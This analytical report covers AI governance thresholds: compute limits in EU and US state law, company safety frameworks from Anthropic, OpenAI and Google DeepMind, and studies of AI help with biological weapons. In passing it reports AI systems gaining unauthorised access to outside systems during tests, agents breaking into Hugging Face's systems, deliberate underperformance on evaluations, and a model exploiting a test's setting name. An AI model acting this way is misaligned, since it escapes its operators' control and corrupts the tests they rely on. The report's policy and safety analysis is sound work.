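The bill New York's legislature originally passed covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law. The amendments replaced the cost test for developers with a revenue test of $500 million, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The final law gives all developers of frontier models some duties, but the law firm Davis Polk notes that the heaviest, including publishing and following a safety framework, fall on large developers.

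Under the change, a new company with rich investors and few customers could spend billions of dollars on a model trained with far more than 10^26 operations and still have only the lighter duties, because its revenue is small. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford lawyers and safety staff, but it reveals little about the model.

New York's financial regulator will enforce the law and has broad power to write further rules, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The federal government may also oppose the state laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

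### How well compute tracks danger

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed compute threshold to be useful. Newer models often outperform much larger old ones. For instance, a Cohere model with 8 billion parameters outperformed BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion. Better data, better training methods and access to tools can all improve a model without a matching rise in training compute.

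Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy. Like Koessler and colleagues, they would use it only as a first filter, and would use capability evaluations to help choose safeguards. They think Hooker overlooks this distinction and misdescribes how existing laws use compute. They are largely right about the laws, since crossing a threshold mainly triggers reporting and assessment.

False alarms are tolerable in a first filter. If a large model turns out to be harmless, its developer has wasted some money on tests. Missing a dangerous small model is more serious, because nobody may look at it again. Hooker's examples of small models that beat large ones are therefore a bigger problem for this defence than harmless large models are.

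Improvements in training methods make this error more likely every year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate held, performance that once took 10^26 FLOP to reach would take about 4.4 × 10^24 three years later, less than half the European threshold. Heim and Koessler reply that such progress is gradual and comes from the whole field, so one developer cannot use it to evade the law. Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold.

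But there are also reasons to raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that as compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will catch companies with fewer resources. Experience may also show that models just above the threshold pose little danger. Society may get better at withstanding attacks, or the number of people who want to carry them out may change. To adjust the threshold correctly, regulators would have to estimate the actual risk, which counting operations was supposed to let them avoid.

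Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other enhancements after the main training run can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by five to twenty. An enhanced model trained with 10^25 FLOP might therefore perform like an unenhanced one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Adding the operations used for enhancements to the training total would not account for this difference, because many enhancements use little compute.

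A developer or user can also get better results from a model without changing its training compute, by using more compute each time it works on a problem. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that its o1 model scored higher the longer it reasoned before answering. Someone with enough money can also run many copies of a model, or have it make a thousand attempts and keep the best. It makes more sense for a regulator to account for this by giving the model ample compute during capability evaluations than by adding the compute of every conversation to the training total. If conversations were counted, a popular model that answers a billion easy questions would look more dangerous than one that spends a month on a single cyberattack.

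### Ways around the count

The rules also leave developers ways to avoid the threshold, such as distillation, in which they train a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's compute total includes the compute used to generate private training text, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

Suppose a student with 30 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, 2 trillion of them written by a teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B. By the rule of six, training the student takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Writing the text takes about two operations per teacher parameter per token, or another 1.6 × 10^24. The total is 3.4 × 10^24, about a third of the European threshold, although the teacher's own training took eleven times as much. Even if the student learned something dangerous from the teacher, the presumption wouldn't apply, and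 the Commission would have to notice the student and designate it.

A developer could also add layers to an existing model and continue training it, which can save much of the cost of starting again. If only the new run counted, most of the compute behind the result would go uncounted. The Commission prevents this by including the compute that went into any weights the new model inherits. California similarly adds the compute from the original training run to that from the developer's later modifications.

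The rule is more lenient when one company modifies another's model. To avoid burdening everyone who fine-tunes a model, the Commission treats the modifier as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so another company could add more compute than the threshold for a new model and still not count as a new provider. Few companies would spend that much on a modification without wanting to sell the result as their own, but the amount of compute the rule allows increases with the compute used to train the original model.

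### How many models the thresholds catch

Kumar and Manning estimated that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two with more than 10^26. They also forecast how many models would exceed these amounts by the end of 2028.

The forecast starts with the total compute available for AI, which it projects will multiply by about 4.1 each year. It assumes that developers will use 40% of this compute to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for release in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to research and to running finished models. It then divides the training share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

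| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Under the median forecasts, the American threshold would at first cover one-fifteenth as many models as the European one, and later about half as many. If the compute used by the largest models quadruples each year, they reach a threshold ten times higher only about 20 months later.

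These numbers may be higher or lower than the number of models each law will cover. They include models that developers may never offer in Europe or America, and possibly image and video generators that aren't general-purpose models. But the database leaves out many less prominent models, and the forecast doesn't count companies that become providers by modifying existing ones. The April 2025 figures are also old for such a fast-moving field, but leading companies often don't publish the parameter and token counts that would make them easy to update.

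*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that, by April 2026, observers expected tens of models to cross the European threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which dated from 2023, but it had not committed to doing so. The Commission can change the threshold or add other indicators, such as test scores.

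Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier. If it covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, it would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which would be easier for a regulator to manage. It also fits the wording of the AI Act, which refers to the most advanced models and, as the Commission interprets it, does not set a fixed level of ability. But a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2028, when it may be far behind the frontier. A moving threshold makes sense if the main worry is unfamiliar abilities, which will probably appear first in the newest models. If the worry is a particular known ability, the threshold should stay at the point where that ability begins, and compute is a poor way to locate that point.

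### American practice without a number

In 2026, the US federal government intervened in the release of particular models without using a public compute threshold. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

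This approach avoids some of the problems with counting operations, because officials with access to a model can respond to what it does, even if its developer trained it with little compute or improved it after training. But a developer can't calculate in advance whether the government will object, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats rival companies alike. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

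The government's next step left more to the companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord followed a series of incidents in which models gained access to outside computer systems during tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies should apply to frontier models. They should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, as should an independent outside auditor. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

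These measures cover matters that a compute threshold can't, such as whether a company's monitoring works. They don't specify how capable a model must be before a company should delay its release, and the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but didn't say when.

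## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

Several of the companies that signed the accord already had policies that tie safeguards to capability thresholds. Anthropic published the first of these safety frameworks in September 2023. It described a series of "AI Safety Levels", each a stricter set of safeguards for more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the next set of safeguards in place in time. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed soon afterwards.

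At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the leading AI companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless mitigated. Taken literally, this is a promise to publish risk thresholds, but most companies responded with capability thresholds. METR, which evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in 2025 and found that nine had capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026).

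### From a threat to a decision

OpenAI's framework is the easiest to follow from start to finish because the company took a model through every stage of it in 2026. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff begin with a threat model, an account of how AI could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It formally tracks a danger only if the route to harm is plausible and measurable, and the harm is severe, was not possible with the tools of about 2021, and is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

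Each area has two thresholds. A model is at the High level if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and at the Critical level if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

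Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses and has the best available tools. Each test has a score, set beforehand, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. If the results leave doubt, staff can add slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out the ability being tested. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

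A company also needs a safety margin, since a model may improve between tests. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better training methods. For example, three times the compute, used three times as efficiently, counts as nine times the effective compute. Anthropic dropped the number a year later. In a log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) says that one set of tests was never designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. OpenAI has no fixed margin, but starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before formally deciding that it has.

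OpenAI's model Astra went through the whole process. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), by 1 September, after further tests and expert assessments, the company had concluded that Astra was Critical and that the new safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks because its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

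This is good evidence that a threshold can make a company accept delay and expense. The new monitoring alone used about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitored, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). But OpenAI wrote its standard for Critical models after it had such a model, then judged that it met that standard. Some work on Astra continued throughout under the new controls. A critic had pointed out a year earlier, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical models. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August it was still promising to do so.

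At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the equivalent decision. So in both companies, the people who make the final decision also answer for the company's commercial success. The staff beneath them matter too. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

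Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and some refer to harm as well as ability. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for cyberattacks if it gives enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks depends only on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues note that the same model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. It left the level undecided in earlier versions of its policy and dropped the category in February 2026.

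### Ruling an ability out

Testers can confirm that a model has an ability by watching the model use it, but a failed test is weaker evidence that the ability is absent. The model may have failed because of weak elicitation, deliberate underperformance or bad luck. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one of every hundred attempts on average. If testers let it try 50 times, there is a 61% chance that it fails every time and looks incapable. An attacker who runs it 500 times has a better than 99% chance of at least one success.

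OpenAI treats a test result as a "lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on a model's ability. If it suspects that a model is underperforming on purpose, it plans either to find a way of testing that overcomes this or to use a cautiously high estimate of the model's ability.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the tests that are quick to run. Anthropic can no longer use these tests to argue that the risk is low, but they don't show that it is high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to resolve the question, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

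Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write working attacks for known software flaws. A perfect score doesn't show how far the ability extends beyond the test, and OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. It built a replacement from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, but that test will become less useful for the same reasons.

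One remedy is to shift the burden of proof. Since 2024, Anthropic has required its staff to make a positive case that a model is still well short of a threshold. This works only while they can make that case. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. But it said that ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like, so it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

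Applying safeguards whenever a company can't rule out a dangerous ability is cautious, and I think it is right when the possible harm is very large. But as tests become less able to rule anything out, more models trigger the safeguards, and the important question becomes whether the safeguards work. The uncertainty also makes it harder to persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it strong evidence to take to governments and competitors, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its case.

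### What the revisions changed

Anthropic has revised its policy often, and most revisions made it stricter in some ways and looser in others.

| Version | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; staff must argue that a model is well short of each threshold | Drops the sixfold buffer; doubles the time allowed between full assessments to six months; the ability to survive and copy itself no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically |
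| 2.1 (March 2025) | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Drops the promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | | Security for the next level need not stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Requires regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some cases | Drops the promise to pause whatever competitors do |
| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | The trust that helps to oversee Anthropic can demand outside review; the company must disclose when it has removed material from a report | Only 200 or more employees, rather than all with regular clearance, must receive the full reports |

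Some of the looser rules have sensible explanations. For example, Anthropic argued that the most likely route to a biological attack at that level involved many users bypassing a model's refusals, so theft by a few skilled employees would add little to the risk. However, Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it first activated the safeguards and had to meet it.

Version 3 made much larger changes. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. For each threshold, the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separately lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies and what the whole industry should do, which Anthropic says it can't commit to alone.

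Anthropic attributed the change both to competitive pressure and to the possibility that no single company could provide the safeguards later models would need. The research institute RAND judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the later levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

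In return, Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The company must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and admit when the risk is significant even if rival models are just as dangerous. Outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for it, or if a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public report leaves out so much that readers can't properly judge it. The reports help anyone trying to follow the company's reasoning, but they are a poor substitute for the old promise, which required Anthropic to stop in circumstances where it now has to explain why it is continuing.

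OpenAI's April 2025 revision also expanded its framework in some ways and narrowed it in others. It made self-improvement a separate category and set conditions for adding new ones. It removed political persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear weapons and self-replication to a list of research subjects. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the framework now applies only to specific dangers that somebody has named and can measure. The research list partly addresses this because it includes abilities that OpenAI can't yet measure well, but having one of those abilities doesn't by itself subject a model to the High or Critical rules.

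The law limits such revisions somewhat. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to meet legal requirements, so they remain largely free to change their voluntary policies.

### Clauses about competitors

All three companies say their safeguards achieve less if others don't adopt similar ones. OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements if a competitor releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

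The last condition is weak on its own. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor's block 60%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they block only 61% and still be more protective than the competitor. Whether that is acceptable depends on the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

Anthropic instead lists the situations in which it would still delay. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay as needed to match them.

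Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which seems to me the most likely of the dangerous situations. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the list doesn't cover. If it decides to continue largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report, which at least makes it harder to use that justification casually.

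### Marks out of a hundred

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 weighted criteria to score the twelve frameworks that companies had published after Seoul. The criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. For each company and criterion, they published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

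Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. These scores predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy, and they measure whether a company wrote a commitment down, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. The standard is also demanding because it draws on older industries, which had decades of accidents to learn from. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Still, a hypothetical company that copied the best existing practice among AI companies on every criterion would score 54%, well above any actual company's score.

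All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate. They tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that states no tolerance still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't examine it. A stated tolerance would also make it obvious when a company later weakened its standards.

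Companies argue against numerical thresholds partly from experience. Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, and that fixed lists of future safeguards were too rigid. It now asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as one. Using numbers hasn't always made its thresholds clear, either. Its AI research threshold includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress, and Anthropic had to clarify what that meant in April 2026 and revise it again in July.

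These objections apply mainly to numerical thresholds for capability, which depend on testing methods that are still immature. A company can decide how much risk to accept before it knows how to measure that risk. If it set a limit of "no more than a one in 10,000 chance a year of causing a thousand deaths", it would struggle to prove that it had stayed within the limit. But critics could argue that the figure was too high, and the company's staff would have to explain which risk estimate they were relying on.

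### Deriving a threshold from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues try to connect the two kinds of number so that an outsider could compare companies and audit them against a common minimum. For attacks that people carry out with a model's help, they start by multiplying attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, as in the invented calculation earlier. They do this for each type of attack with and without AI, then add up the differences. They use test scores as evidence of how much a model would raise the chance of success.

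Many attacks succeed only if every step does, so the probabilities of the steps multiply. In another invented example, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year to rob companies through their computer networks. They can get in by tricking an employee, which works 30% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 20% of the time. At least one of these works 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%, of the time. They must then complete three more steps, each of which works half the time, so the overall chance of success is 0.44 × 0.5³, or 5.5%. If each successful attack costs $1 million, the annual damage is $550 million.

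If a model raises the chance of success at each of the last three steps to 60%, the overall chance becomes 9.5%, and the damage rises by about $400 million a year.

The last stage adjusts for how the company releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an "exposure scalar", which they set at 1 for a model that the public can use through the company's own service. The scalar is lower if only approved customers have access, and can be higher if the company publishes the weights. If it were 0.1 for approved customers and 3 for published weights, the model in the example would add $40 million of harm a year in the first case and $1.2 billion in the second. Under a limit of $1 billion, the company could sell access to the model but not publish its weights.

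The scalar determines the result in the example, yet it has the least evidence behind it of any input. Anterola and colleagues say that their attack volumes, success probabilities, division of harm among types of attack, and scalars are their own estimates, chosen for illustration. The best-supported figure is the total annual cost of cybercrime, about $500 billion, but its 90% range runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so a model that made cybercrime 1% worse could add anywhere from $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Their evidence on capability comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which doesn't show that a model would succeed against real defenders.

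Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a numerical threshold for biological weapons. For AI research, they look for a break from the previous rate of AI progress instead of estimating expected harm, because faster progress could worsen many dangers at once. They don't intend the cyber calculation to determine whether a company may release a model, and it isn't ready for that use.

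It does identify what an auditor would need to find out. Better estimates would require records of real attacks, more realistic tests and independent checks on how often safeguards fail. Companies already collect some of this information. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to get round its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for its predecessor. If auditors could verify such figures and compare them with how determined attackers behave, they could start to replace the guessed values with measured ones.

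## Help with biological weapons

Even without a number for it, companies broadly agree on how to describe a biological threshold. By July 2025, every safety framework from a leading AI company mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). (An LLM is a large language model.)

Few people have both the intent to carry out a biological attack and the skill to do it. The worry is that a model could supply the skill, so that more people could carry out an attack even if no more people wanted to. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 1,000 people in the world wanted to release a dangerous pathogen and one in 500 of them knew how, two people would have both the intent and the skill. If a model raised the share to one in 50, there would be 20.

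Anthropic gives two reasons for treating biological weapons differently from other crimes that require skill. A virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker first infects. Biotechnology has also become cheaper and more standardised, so materials and equipment are less of an obstacle, and a lack of know-how may now be a larger part of what stops attackers.

### Known weapons and new ones

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that the frameworks of the Forum's members share one threshold, with slight variations. A model reaches it when it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon, compared with other available resources. Several companies also have a threshold for models that help experts to develop new weapons.

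| Company | Helping novices with known weapons | Helping experts with new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use a potentially catastrophic weapon | Stands in for the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new one without human intervention |
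| Google DeepMind (as of May 2025) | Significantly helps someone with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties | None |

The thresholds in the middle column concern the number of possible attackers, since far more people have a science degree than have worked on dangerous pathogens. Those on the right concern how bad an attack could be. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. It describes a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from the best programmes, but without any of the perhaps few hundred people in the world who could lead the work. A model could cross one threshold and not the other. For example, a model that could patiently teach established methods, but knew nothing beyond them, might help a novice greatly and be of little use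 to this team.

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new weapons in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic called the change a clarification. The new wording is more precise but looks harder to meet, because a model could save such a team a lot of work without being able to replace a world-leading specialist.

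### Acting before the evidence was in

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, which has stricter safeguards than the level 2 applied to all its earlier models. It had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for these safeguards, but it could no longer confidently rule that out. It also wanted to test and improve the safeguards before a model definitely required them.

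The safeguards include classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons information. They are meant to stop long, connected help with making a weapon, not single facts anyone could look up. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. The weights are so large that copying them out under this limit would take a long time, making a thief easier to catch.

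In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out online tasks, as High for biological and chemical risk. The company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as precautionary. It gave the same explanation when it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High.

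In 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon, an ability the company had been unable to rule out in Opus 4. Only vetted users have direct access to Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic applies biological safeguards to Fable 5.1, the version it offers more widely.

The argument about Anthropic's newest models is now about the threshold for new weapons. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, people wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario with the model's help, and experts graded them. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the results, reports that the experts judged no plan to be both highly improved by the model and credible to carry out. The model tended to overcomplicate its designs and was poor at distinguishing workable approaches from unworkable ones.

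In June, Anthropic again judged that its new model, Mythos 5, had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This might have been enough to put the model over the threshold under the old wording, which Anthropic had replaced only weeks earlier.

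For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic came to the same conclusion, with some uncertainty. In an outside review, MCNAIR urged the company to work with third parties on new tests, run more evaluations with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for this threshold in May, with Claude Opus 4.8.

OpenAI tests models on biological prediction and design to see whether they have reached its Critical level, and it asks outside experts to help decide which scores should count as a warning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model predicts how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. An error score of 9.40 or lower would count as a warning, and Astra scored about 13.

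A low score can be weak evidence of low ability, as an older test shows. The model had to identify which one of five proteins binds to a target, without being told that only one does. The warning level was 30%, and Astra scored zero, below its weaker predecessor's 7.6%. But anyone who knew that exactly one protein was right would score about 20% by guessing, and some trial versions of the model had worked out that there was only one from the name of a setting in the test's software. OpenAI has retired the test, partly for this reason.

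### Written tests and written plans

On written tests, the best models have outperformed specialists since early 2025. The main evidence is the Virology Capabilities Test, designed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its 279 questions cover laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot experiments, and exclude explicitly hazardous material. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post on later research.

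The test is hard partly because of its format. For each question, the virologists had to select every true statement from a list of four to ten, so one mistake made the whole answer wrong. They had 15 to 30 minutes and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions that don't involve images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). SecureBio measured Astra at 57.8% in 2026, the highest result it had seen. Astra's score excludes questions the model refused to answer and may cover a different set of questions, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

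Developers have run uplift trials to find out whether novices can use such knowledge. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People who used Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer mistakes that would have ruined the plan. A similar experiment in 2023, when models were much weaker, had found no significant difference.

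A larger comparison, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested 57 biology novices on questions and computer-based problems instead of attack plans. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program. Most of them did a single long task, either with models or without, and had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

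Novices with models were about 4.2 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models were from 2025, and several predated Anthropic's level 3 protections, so that figure is weak evidence about the safeguards on current models.

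Participants in the study knew which group they were in, and a few found some of the questions posted online, but these weaknesses can't easily explain such a large effect. Most surprisingly, the models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence about practical work is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks in summer 2025 in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. A random half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that block dangerous answers.

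The five tasks together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants first measured small volumes of liquid. Three core tasks followed: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The last task was to measure genetic material. Nobody gave the participants instructions or told them which materials to use, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

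Four of the 77 people with access to AI models (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance would produce.

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell task, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and the people with models finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also broke the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step.

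After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62, which would mean that they helped substantially.

This does not prove that models gave no useful help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The actual rates were lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing the core tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell such models, helped fund the trial, but the researchers registered their main question in advance and the funders had no authority over the design.

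### Why good advice produced few finished experiments

The two studies tested models of the same generation, yet the top of the laboratory range (2.62) is below the bottom of the range for written tasks (2.63). Several differences between the tasks could explain this.

Experts write the questions in tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, so each question already contains the right details in the right vocabulary. A novice whose cell cultures are dying may not know which details matter, and may not notice when a model's answer is wrong. This happened in the DNA task, where the models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials. People who used the models submitted their first orders sooner than the others, but were no more likely to order the right things.

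Some of the skills are also hard to put into words, such as recognising healthy cells by eye or keeping a sample free of contamination. The group with language models and the group without them both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. Over the eight weeks, the group with models came to think less of them, while the other group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

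Poor use of the models may be part of the explanation, since 40% of participants with access never uploaded a picture. But participants who used the models more did no better in the cell task, so more use wouldn't necessarily have helped.

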